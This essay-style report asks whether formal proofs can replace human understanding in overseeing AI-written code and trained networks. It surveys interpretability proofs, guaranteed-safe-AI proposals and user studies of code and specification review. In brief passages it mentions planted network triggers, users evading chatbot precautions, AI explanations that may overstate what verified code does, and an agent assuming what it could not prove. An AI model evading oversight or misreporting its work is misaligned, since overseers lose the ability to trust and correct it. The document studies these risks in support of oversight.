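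Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows the main theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that someone who wants to use a step from the written proof still has to check that step. The same applies to an overseer who receives a verified program with an AI's explanation of how it works. The verification covers only the program, so the explanation could describe a different method or overstate what the program does.

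### What carries over to AI-designed code

An overseer can approve verified code much as mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof. A trusted person writes the statement in a separate file before any agent starts work. When the agent finishes, tools confirm that it proved that exact statement and list everything it assumed. Several checkers also examine the exported proof. The overseer reads the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. In OpenAI's August release, the statements made up only about 0.3% of the Lean text, according to Kallel and El Louadi. Fukui adds that a statement deserves more scrutiny if whoever wrote the proof also chose the statement, as coding agents often do.

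It is much harder to find an agreed statement of what an AI system should do than of a mathematical problem. The Riemann hypothesis fits in one sentence, and its meaning has stayed the same since 1859. A description of what an AI system should do would be far longer, and people would have to revise it whenever they gave the system new tools, users or tasks. A computer couldn't confirm that the description matched what they wanted. Kallel and El Louadi explain that a computer could compare it only with another formal description, which someone would then have to judge to be right or wrong.

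A proved theorem also needs no maintenance. Once proved, the Riemann hypothesis would stay proved even if nobody ever understood the proof. But a laboratory has to change its training code for new chips and new models, and each change needs a new proof and sometimes a new statement of what must be proved.

Computer-checked proof works best for parts of AI systems that have short, stable specifications. A matrix multiplication routine has to give the right product, whatever model it helps to train. The Lion optimizer's limit on the size of each weight would also fit on one line of Lean.

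## Trained neural networks: what readable training code leaves unknown

A Lean proof of Lion's weight limit would apply to every network that Lion trains, including one that gives dangerous medical advice. The limit follows from the training procedure, but a network's behavior depends on the particular weights the procedure produces.

A network with one weight shows how training code can be readable and still leave the trained network unknown. The network multiplies its input by the weight, and a short training program adjusts the weight to fit some examples. If the examples pair 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, the weight ends up at 2 and the network doubles numbers. If they pair 1 with 3 and 2 with 6, the weight ends up at 3 and the network triples them. The code is the same in both cases, so someone who reads only the code can't know which network it produced. They could find out by looking at the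 weight, but a large language model has billions of weights, and each affects the output only in combination with many others.

| If the training code is | People know | They still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | What each step of training does | What the network has learned from its data |
| Verified | That the program carries out the specified steps | Whether the resulting network gives good answers |
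| Understood | Why training lowers the loss and when it will fail | How the network gets its low loss, and what it will do with unfamiliar inputs |

The code that runs a trained network doesn't help much either. It is mostly matrix multiplications, and a programmer can describe each one without being able to predict the network's answer.

### A network that picks the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove how well trained networks perform. They trained 151 small transformers, changing only the random seed, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. A programmer could write this in one line of code, but each network used 8,320 weights.

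Each of the four numbers has 64 possible values, so there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Running a network on all of them gives its exact accuracy. The average was 99.92%, or about 13,000 wrong answers per network. This check requires no knowledge of how the network works. But each extra number multiplies the number of inputs by 64, and Gross and colleagues chose four numbers because five would have made the check impractical. With 20 numbers, the check would take about 2^70 times as much computing as training GPT-3, an early large language model.

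To write a shorter proof, the researchers needed to know how the networks found the answer. They used mechanistic interpretability, which means working out from a network's weights what algorithm it runs. The networks first give each input number a share of "attention", with larger numbers getting more. On average, raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4. The networks then copy the numbers to the output in proportion to their attention and answer with the number that has the highest total.

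| Input | Attention on 40 | Attention on the other numbers |
|---|---|---|
| (12, 7, 31, 40) | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |
| (12, 7, 39, 40) | 77% | 23% |
| (39, 39, 39, 40) | 53% | 47% |

This explanation shows where errors are most likely. In the last row, 40 is only slightly ahead, so a small disturbance elsewhere in the network could change the answer. The copying step is also unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 1 input in 7,000.

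### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

Each of the shorter proofs has two parts. The first is a theorem that, for every network of this design, a certain calculation on the weights never gives a figure above the network's true accuracy. The second is the result of that calculation for a particular network. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by how much computing the calculation takes.

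The medium-length proof checks the network only on inputs that contain the largest number, the last number and one other number, such as (12, 12, 40, 31) and (25, 25, 40, 31). Attention produces a weighted average, so a mixture of 12 and 25 can't do more harm than the worse of the two would alone. If the network is right on all the simpler inputs, it must therefore also be right on inputs such as (12, 25, 40, 31). The number of cases is on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴.

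The shortest proofs use the fact that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size, and they assume the worst case for anything this fact doesn't cover.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
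| The same, without tracking how parts of the network are connected | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Use the full explanation, with a crude limit on errors in one part | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, and only the guarantee differs. The medium-length proof guarantees no more than about 787,000 wrong answers, which is around 60 times the real number.

A proof gives a weak guarantee when it combines worst cases that can't happen together. For example, one part of a network might add 0 to the right answer's score when the last number is odd and 10 when it is even, while another part does the reverse. Together they always add 10. But if a proof bounds each part separately, the worst case for each is 0, so the proof guarantees only that the total is at least 0.

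Gross and colleagues tried 102 types of proof. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. But among short proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that matched the simple explanation more closely, so the strength of a guarantee can also be used to test an explanation.

For longer inputs, a proof was possible only with the explanation. With 20 numbers, the medium-length method guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 88.4% in under two minutes. Sampling suggested that the true figure was about 99.5%.

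### Small errors that might add up

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. A network calculates attention by multiplying several matrices. Replacing each with a simpler one causes only a small error, and in practice these errors don't build up much. But the researchers couldn't find a short explanation for this, so they had to assume in the proof that the errors reinforce each other as much as possible.

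A thousand errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.3, but a proof that can't rule out that they all have the same sign has to allow for 10. For the attention calculation, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee was useless. The researchers suspect that many networks have no short, human-readable explanation of why such errors stay small. They suggest estimating typical errors instead of worst-case ones, but this would give up the certainty of a proof.

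Whether the method scales is still an open question. Gross and colleagues write that it can be applied to larger models only if interpretability scales to them. They planned to move on to a slightly more complex transformer that does modular addition, which is arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock face. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to judge explanations of networks and cites two later papers that use it, by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

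This experiment is some of the most direct evidence on whether verification can replace understanding. With four numbers, verification was enough because a computer could try every input. With 20, the proof depended on knowing how the network worked, and the researchers couldn't shorten one part of the calculation, which they didn't fully understand. But only whoever constructs the proof needs this knowledge. An overseer could rely on the result after checking the theorem's statement and running the calculation. The task was a toy one, and the theorems don't account for computer rounding, which the researchers left for later work.

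### Turning a network into a program

Another approach is to extract a readable program from the network and examine that instead. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this with a system called MIPS. It works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry some stored numbers from each step to the next. MIPS has four stages:

1. Train networks of different sizes and look for the smallest that does the task perfectly in tests.
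2. Simplify its weights without changing what it computes.
3. Group the stored values into a limited set of states. For adding two binary numbers there were four, one for each combination of output digit and carry digit.
4. Search for short formulas that reproduce the steps between states, and write them as a Python program.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that saw only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't. The researchers had left out any task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so the success rate of just over half applies to easy cases. MIPS failed when the stored values were too noisy to group correctly, or when the network used continuous quantities. One task it failed to solve was finding the largest number seen so far.

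The second stage changed the programs a lot. Michaud and colleagues show two versions of the program from a network that adds up the last five numbers in a list. Here *x* is the newest number.

```
Without stage 2                      With stage 2

next_a = -b + c + 190                next_a = x
next_b = b - c - d - e + x + 480     next_b = a
next_c = b - e + 8                   next_c = b
next_d = -b + e - x + 472            next_d = c
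next_e = a + b - e - 187             next_e = d
output = 483 - next_d                output = next_a + next_b + next_c

+ next_d + next_e
```

Both versions are readable and give the same outputs. If the list is a 1 followed by zeros, each prints 1 five times and then 0. The version on the right stores the last five numbers and adds them, so a reader can see why this happens. To see it in the version on the left, a reader has to follow the 1 through five lines of arithmetic. Someone asked to make the left version add the last six numbers would hardly know what to change first.

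Michaud and colleagues also proved that the extracted program for binary addition works for any binary numbers. The proof covers the Python program, while the evidence that the network does the same thing comes from tests. A developer who wanted the guarantee would have to use the program instead of the network.

Huang, Jackson and Lee (2026) used a trained transformer to find an apparently new algorithm for calculating the zeta map, which they report in *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Dyck paths have equal numbers of up and down steps and never go below their starting height. The zeta map turns each Dyck path into one of the same length, and never turns two different paths into the same one. Mathematicians already had several ways to calculate it.

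Huang and colleagues trained a network with 339,716 weights on paths of 26 steps, of which there are 742,900. The network attended to steps at particular heights and skipped many of the up steps. When the researchers blocked attention to all up steps, accuracy hardly fell, so this pattern wasn't an accident. They also recovered the height at each step from the network's internal numbers with 84% accuracy.

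These clues led them to an algorithm they call the scaffolding map. In effect, it reads the steps from highest to lowest, and from right to left within each height.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | up | up | down | up | down | down |
| Height afterwards | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

For this path, the algorithm reads steps 4 and 2, then 5, 3 and 1, and finally 6. The new path is up, up, down, down, up, down. Huang and colleagues proved that the algorithm matches the zeta map for paths of every length, except for a convention about direction.

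As with binary addition, the proof covers the algorithm but not the network, which the researchers say carries out only a "fuzzy" version of it. That difference would matter to an overseer who had to approve the network, though not to a mathematician who wants the algorithm. Huang and colleagues also note that even small networks can learn different internal solutions from different random starting points, although all 151 of Gross and colleagues' networks used the same one. An explanation of one network therefore may not fit another trained with the same code.

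### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers would leave the network unexplained and demand proofs about its actions. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that such proofs are the only way to be sure of controlling artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. They say people can require even "inscrutable" systems to prove that each action they recommend is safe.

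*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the three parts such a proof would need. The right-hand column below applies them to a simple case, an AI system that controls a heated tank.

| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the AI's actions affect the world | At full power, the tank warms by 1 to 2 degrees a minute |
| Safety specification | States which outcomes are acceptable | The tank never goes above 50 degrees |
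| Verifier | Proves that an action meets the specification if the world model is right | From 35 degrees, 7 minutes at full power gives at most 49 |

The verifier would approve 7 minutes and reject 8, because 8 minutes could bring the tank to 51 degrees. It doesn't matter how the AI system arrived at its proposal.

Dalrymple and colleagues think tests can't provide this kind of assurance. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. A network could also contain a deliberately planted trigger that is practically impossible to find by testing.

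Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible verifiers by the strength of their guarantees, and the highest level requires a proof short enough for people to read. They add in a footnote that the level below is enough for formal proofs, because people need to understand only the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines long. But they want people to be able to understand the world model, which describes the network's surroundings, because a correct proof based on a wrong model is worthless. Their proposal therefore reduces the need to understand the network by requiring people to understand the world model.

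Errors in the world model weaken a guarantee over time. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, the guarantee holds with probability at least 0.999^n after n steps. That lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool on its landing software. The tool could show that the program was free of certain internal faults, but not that the rover would land safely or that its computer wouldn't short-circuit. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the failure risk in Mars missions.

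Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be reliable without being exact. The tank's model gives a range of heating rates, and the proof holds for all of them. If the tank started to warm by 3 degrees a minute, a monitor could detect this and hand control to a simpler backup system. A commenter on the LessWrong copy argued that monitoring would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. But the guarantee depends on the world model, and the monitor checks whether that model still fits.

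The harder cases involve biology and people. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make anything harmful. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body, with about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares what such proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

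Ammann thinks a much simpler model would be enough. A virus can't infect anyone if none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell, so checking each viral protein against the proteins on the surface of human cells would suffice. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies. A commenter on Dickson's post adds that Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested something narrower, a machine that can't make certain known pathogens. That is much easier to specify, but the specification wouldn't cover new pathogens.

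Ammann largely agrees with Dickson about chatbots. Natural language is so open-ended that specifying safety seems intractable, and Ammann recommends the approach for better-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains. Yet Ammann also says the approach is meant for AI systems capable of exploiting human psychology. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of Ammann's post asks how anyone could build a reliable model of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a set of possible human behaviours and proving safety for each. But if the set includes everything a manipulated person might do, few useful actions are likely to be provably safe.

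Dickson also accuses the approach's supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe answers that Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications that include probabilities, so a proof could show that harm is unlikely rather than impossible. The correction is fair, but allowing probabilities doesn't make them easier to calculate for a virus or a conversation.

Even a perfect proof is useful only if it describes the machine actually in use. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't see which program is running, and inspecting a DNA machine down to its transistors may be impossible. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need continuous physical inspections. Ammann proposes cryptographic checks built into the hardware to confirm that a proof applies to a particular system.

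### The work in 2026

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest test of these ideas described here. It began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions.

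The programme has since changed direction. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved so quickly that there was little point in paying a team to develop specialised ones. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann writes in the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The first applications are now in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea was a verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure.

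Dickson predicted that AI would help with proofs long before it helped with modelling the world. AI now does help with proofs. Defending the approach, Ammann pointed to AI success on a benchmark of formal mathematics rising from 26% to 63% in a year, and AI agents have since written the proofs for the compression library lean-zip. The move to cybersecurity is consistent with Dickson's prediction that modelling the world would take longer, since software is much easier to model than a virus or a person. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI-assisted work on verified software but says it is no substitute for work on AI safety.

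Ammann's thesis also describes a way to prove properties of neural networks without explaining how the networks work. A neural certificate is a trained function that works like the Lyapunov function in the Lion proof. For a network controlling a power grid, it might assign each state of the grid a number that must fall at every step until the grid is stable. AI does the hard work of finding such a function, and a small trusted program checks it. The people relying on the proof don't have to know why the controller or the certificate works, but they do have to trust the model of the grid and agree on what "stable" means.

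As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and the assumptions around them, "exactly the artifacts humans need to understand and audit carefully". The programme therefore spends part of its funding on tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions in the specifications they review.

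## Experiments on people who read code, check specifications and explain programs

The review tools ARIA is funding will help only if people can recognise a problem in a specification when shown a case that reveals it. Researchers have tested how well people do this, and how well they understand code they have just read or that an AI has written for them. Participants in these experiments answered questions whose answers the researchers already knew, whereas Herrmann and Pallez described their own struggle with FunSearch's bin-packing rules. However, most of the programs in the experiments were short, and many of the participants were students.

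### Developers who said they understood

Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, asked 50 students and 13 professional developers to read methods (named pieces of a program) from ten Java systems. Each person got up to eight methods of roughly 50 lines and could search the web or look at the surrounding code. They then clicked either "I understood the method" or "I cannot understand the method". Anyone who claimed to understand had to answer three questions with the code hidden: what a name meant, what a call to another part of the system did, and why the method used some outside component.

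De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2025), in *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, reanalysed 440 of these attempts. Participants claimed to understand the method in 304 of them, and they answered as follows.

| Correct answers | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 77 | 25% |
| Two | 138 | 45% |
| One | 72 | 24% |
| None | 17 | 6% |

Scalabrino and colleagues count someone as fully understanding the code only if all three answers are correct. By that standard, three-quarters of the claims to understand the code were wrong. Some people may have forgotten a detail once the code disappeared, but in 89 cases they got at most one answer right.

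The researchers mainly wanted to find out whether a computer could predict understanding from the code itself. They tried 121 measures, including line length, the quality of names and comments, the number of branches, and the reader's experience. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one, no measure's correlation with understanding was further from 0 than 0.16. Combining the measures raised this to 0.37 at best, and the predictions were still off by about one answer out of three on average.

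They give an example of why readable code can be hard to understand. Four short lines fetch a website's cookies and attach them to a request, and the names make this obvious. But a developer who hasn't used that library may not know whether the fetching step can return nothing or cause an error, and only the library's documentation might explain this.

Interviews with five experienced developers gave a different impression. All five said good names helped, and four mentioned readability in general. The researchers suggest that unreadable code may tire people over a working day, which a test lasting a few minutes wouldn't detect. The interviews also produced more mistaken claims. Three developers said they understood a method that had misled earlier participants, but when the interviewer asked for a precise description, one realised they didn't know why it contained a loop.

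These measures are only stand-ins for readability, because participants did not have to restate each line, predict an output or change the code. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020) mentions an earlier study in which the number of branches and the depth of nesting did correlate with students' exam results. In that exam, students had to trace what code would do, which is closer to following each line than to knowing what the code is for.

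De Silva and colleagues tried newer prediction methods, including two language models, and added 100 snippets that 121 students had rated for readability. Predicting a score for a single piece of code often worked no better than guessing at random or always giving the most common answer. Predicting which of two pieces people would, on average, find easier beat such guesses in 96.8% of the set-ups. Such a tool might therefore help a team choose between two versions of a program, but it couldn't certify that either was easy enough to understand. Predictions for individual developers were less reliable, which fits Scalabrino and colleagues' finding that understanding depended slightly more on the reader than on the code.

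### Beginners and faulty AI-written code

Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, gave functions written by Code Llama, an older language model, to 32 students who had taken one Python course. In each task, a student read a description of what a function should do and worked out the right output for three inputs. The student then read the model's function and predicted what it would return for the same inputs. Half the functions were wrong, and the researchers had warned the students to expect bugs.

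One description was for a function that reverses each word in a list and then sorts the list. The table shows how a correct version and a faulty version process the input (cat, dog).

| Step | Correct function | Faulty function |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse each word | tac, god | tac, god |
| Sort the list | god, tac | god, tac |
| Reverse each word again | Not in this version | dog, cat |
| Output | god, tac | dog, cat |

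A student who reads only the description and trusts the code will answer "god, tac" both times, which is right for the first function and wrong for the second.

Students got all three outputs right for 59% of the descriptions but only 32.5% of the functions. They did significantly worse on faulty functions than on correct ones. That difference is hard to interpret, because a student could get the outputs of a correct function right by repeating the answers from the first part without reading any code. Many seem to have done so. Of the 32 students, 29 gave the same answer in both parts at least once when the code produced a different output, although only three said they had assumed the code worked.

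Noticing a fault was also easier than understanding it. Half the students (16) reported seeing that a function was wrong without being able to predict its output. Ten of them could say exactly where the code differed from the description.

More than half the students also met Python features they didn't know, such as `[::-1]`, which reverses a word, so they couldn't read code that a professional would find readable. The study can't show that AI-written code is harder to understand, because nobody read human-written functions for comparison. It is also weak evidence about professionals, who would know the notation and could run the function.

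### What a formal specification allows

A proof can show that a robot will always obey a specification, but somebody has to judge whether obeying it is enough. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether 62 adults could make this judgment. Thirteen of them were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems. Participants saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game and a specification of how the blue team could move. They had to decide whether every plan the specification allowed would win the game.

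The specifications were in signal temporal logic, which can express rules such as "at every step from 0 to 20" and "at some step from 0 to 30". Suppose blue has 30 steps to reach a goal and loses if it comes within one space of a red player. A specification might have two rules:

1. At some step from 0 to 30, blue is at the goal.
2. At every step from 0 to 20, blue is more than one space from red.

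| Plan | Obeys both rules? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep away from red throughout and reach the goal at step 18 | Yes | Blue wins |
| Wait until step 20, pass next to red at step 25 and reach the goal at step 28 | Yes | Blue loses |

The second plan shows that the specification is inadequate, but a reader who stops after finding the first will approve it.

Participants were right 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three possible answers (all plans win, some plans lose, or no plan can obey the rules). They were usually right when a specification guaranteed a win, but wrong more than half the time when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that some people looked for one winning plan instead of considering all the plans.

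Unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy did not differ significantly between specifications shown as formulas, in English and as decision trees. Each participant saw all three formats, and people preferred the English. Those familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that called such specifications interpretable or something similar, and found that none had tested this on people.

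Checking a single case seems to be easier. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), students and researchers who knew a related logic judged whether one sequence of events obeyed a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the results and reported that these participants did better than people who had to consider every plan. But one class of students had trouble recognising sequences that broke the formula.

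Working through examples might help people notice bad plans they would otherwise overlook. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 55 adults in a similar game. There were only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Some participants had to draw three winning plans that obeyed a specification before approving it, or a losing plan before rejecting it.

| Group | Average time | Correct |
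|---|---|---|
| No examples required | 20 minutes | 62% |
| Examples required, with no feedback | 36 minutes | 66% |
| Examples required, with a computer checking that they obeyed the rules | 40 minutes | 67% |

The exercise roughly doubled the time people took, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Without feedback, 34% of the plans people drew broke the specification. People who followed the rules could still go wrong, because finding three winning plans doesn't rule out a losing one. One participant's better method was to imagine a robot trying to get caught.

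Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having a computer find them. A computer could do this easily in the game because the rules for winning are exact, but the researchers used them to represent intentions that nobody can write down so precisely, such as "complete the task safely". Most participants were new to the notation and had one practice session. Professionals would have more experience, but they would also face much longer specifications. The longest in the first experiment had 49 symbols.

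### Reviewing specifications written by AI

Expert review can find errors that proofs don't. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AuXSpec*, had language models write Lean specifications and programs for 3,037 exercises from the website LeetCode. Each exercise had two versions of the condition for a correct answer, a plain mathematical statement and a form that Lean could run on test cases. All had passed their tests and review by AI judges before the checks in the table.

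| Check | Exercises checked | Exercises with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to prove that the two versions agree | 3,037 | 31 |
| Expert review against the original description | 300 | 21 |
| Trying to prove that the program meets the specification | 300 | 1 more |

Reviewers found errors in 7% of the exercises they covered, while the first round of proofs revealed errors in 1%. In nine cases, reviewers found the same misunderstanding in both versions. Suppose an exercise asks for the largest number in a list, and both versions require only that no number in the list be larger than the answer. Both would accept 100 for the list (3, 5), so it would still be possible to prove that the versions agree.

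This result isn't comparable with those from the capture-the-flag games, which look much worse. Wang and colleagues' reviewers were experts, and they had a written description to check each exercise against. Also, 21 out of 300 is not a success rate, because nobody knows how many errors there were to find. The later proofs revealed one that the reviewers had missed.

AI tools can also help people write specifications that a verifier accepts. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), seven master's students added missing conditions to small programs in Dafny, a language designed for verification. With an AI tool, they succeeded in 18 of 21 tasks (85.7%). A task counted as a success if the program passed the verifier, so a student could succeed with a loop invariant they couldn't explain. The developers in Lahiri's TiCoder study had an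 easier job, since they only had to say which output they wanted for a particular input.

### Learning a library with and without AI

People who write a program themselves usually learn something about how it works. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether this still happens when an AI helps. The study recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Anthropic describes the participants as "mostly junior", but more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

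Everyone had 35 minutes for two tasks, such as writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Half the participants, chosen at random, could also use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI, in which they had to find errors, say what code does and explain the ideas behind the library.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors and narrowest on questions about reading code. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

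Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because they made more mistakes, typically three each, compared with one. In Trio, for example, some functions do nothing until the program "awaits" them. Someone who forgets to await one gets a warning and has to learn the rule to clear the warning, but people who paste in working code may never see it.

Screen recordings showed six ways of using the assistant.

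| What participants did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
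| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The first and fourth groups both got their code from the AI, but the fourth then asked how the code worked. People who typed out the AI's code took longer than those who pasted it, but scored about the same on the quiz.

Participants chose how to use the assistant, so these figures can't show that asking questions caused the higher scores. People who ask good questions may learn faster anyway, and the top score comes from only two people. The random assignment supports only the comparison between having the assistant and not having it. That comparison covers about an hour with one library, and the researchers told everyone to work as fast as they could. The researchers expect coding agents to have a larger effect because they leave less for the person to do, but they didn't test one.

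Experiments on other subjects also suggest that the effect of AI help depends on who does the work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Access to a basic GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48%, but students who had used it scored 17% lower than the others on a later exam without it. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic communication by doing the task themselves while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved substantially.

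### Approving a change without understanding it

*Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) argues that AI removes a safeguard against changing code without understanding it. Programmers who don't understand an unfamiliar system will usually fail visibly when they try to make a difficult change to it. When an AI makes the change and it passes the tests, a reviewer can approve it while mistakenly believing they understand it.

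Shen and Tamkin's experiment fits this argument. Everyone with the AI assistant finished the second task, while 4 of the 26 people without it ran out of time, so finishing didn't show who had learned the library. But the participants were partly aware of the problem. The AI group rated their own learning lower, and some said they wished they had paid more attention to the details.

Spinellis also expects junior programmers to be at greater risk, because people who lack a skill often can't tell that they lack it. The specification experiment suggests that experience doesn't reliably protect people, since the participants who knew formal methods were just as confident in their wrong answers.

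The third part of the argument is that language models produce code that looks right even when it is wrong, and that people tend to trust automated systems. The behavior of the beginners who repeated their expected answers for faulty functions is consistent with this. However, Spinellis gives no figures for how many faults reviewers miss, and a test of whether AI-written faults are harder to spot would also require reviewers to look for comparable faults in human-written code. Experienced reviewers do catch some problems. For example, Philipp's human reviewer noticed that an agent had assumed what it couldn't prove.

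These error rates can't be applied directly to an AI laboratory. Researchers there know their own systems, can run experiments and can ask colleagues, whereas most participants had minutes with code they had never seen. But laboratory code is also far longer, and a mistake may show up only after days of training. Experts can also disagree. The safety researchers who judged AI-written proposals for *TASTE* at first agreed barely more often than chance. Understanding a program includes being able to change it without breaking it, but none of the experiments asked people to come back weeks later and do this.

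## Which property each oversight task needs

People often overrate how well they understand code, so it helps to know which oversight tasks require understanding. Suppose AI agents rewrite the program that removes duplicates from a laboratory's training data. The specification requires the output to contain every distinct document exactly once, in order of first appearance. The people overseeing this program have five tasks.

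| Task | What is enough | What helps | What adds little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the program does what people asked | Verification, if the specification is right | A readable specification | Understanding the code |
| Notice functions nobody asked for | Verification, if the specification rules out everything else | Readable code and a reason for each part | A proof about the output alone |
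| Predict what the program will do in new conditions | Understanding | A proof that covers the new conditions | Readable code alone |
| Repair or change the program | Understanding, or verification if the specification stays the same | Readable code, if people make the change | A proof about the old version |
| Decide whether to use the program, and answer for that decision | No single property | Proofs, and colleagues who understand the parts | Reading every line |

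A proof is enough to confirm that the program meets its specification, because the proof covers every possible collection of documents. Somebody still has to compare the specification with what people wanted. For example, if two copies of a news article differ only in the date at the top, they count as distinct under the specification, so the program will keep both.

The same proof wouldn't reveal a function that nobody asked for. The program could produce the right list and also send every document to an outside server. The laboratory could forbid this in the specification or run the program without network access, but only if someone thought of it. Someone reading the code may notice problems that nobody anticipated. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of developers who work with AI, one fix silently disabled the checks on incoming data, but the program still worked when people ran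 it. Only participants who had set aside time to read the code caught faults like this. Readers can still miss unwanted behaviour, because an attacker can plant it in exactly the layer where inspection stops, as Dykstra recalls Ken Thompson demonstrating in 1984.

Now suppose the collection grows from one billion documents to 100 billion. The proof guarantees the right output if the program finishes, but not that the computer has enough memory for it to finish. Someone who understands the design knows that the program keeps a 16-byte fingerprint of each distinct document in memory and compares full texts only when two fingerprints match. They can predict that it will need up to 1.6 terabytes for fingerprints instead of 16 gigabytes. The laboratory could also prove a limit on memory, but someone would have to ask for it. Following each line isn't always enough to make a prediction, as Herrmann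 and Pallez found with FunSearch's rule c14.

If the laboratory only wants the program to run faster, agents can rewrite it and a prover can check the new version, as happened with lean-zip. If the laboratory also wants to remove near-duplicates, people have to decide which documents the program should keep. Document A may resemble B, and B may resemble C, although A and C have little in common. People then have to decide whether to keep one of the three or two. The old proof doesn't help because the old specification doesn't cover this choice.

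An executive deciding whether to use the program needs to know what the proof covers, what it assumes, what nobody has tested, and who could repair the program. They wouldn't learn much of this by reading the code. If the program later removes the wrong documents, they will have to explain why using it was reasonable, and saying that the proof was valid may not be enough.

### Whether a proof can replace understanding

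Lahiri argues that once developers accept AI-written code with little or no review, formal specifications become the only scalable way to check that it matches what users want. Shafto, Ono and Kominers (2026), in *What Happens When the World is Run on Code No One Understands?*, call for mathematical verification to become a national mission. A general argument for letting verification replace understanding would have three premises:

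1. Overseers need justified confidence that a program has certain properties.
2. People can write those properties down precisely.
3. A checked proof gives justified confidence that the program has those properties, whoever wrote the program or the proof.

If all three are true, overseers don't need to understand the program.

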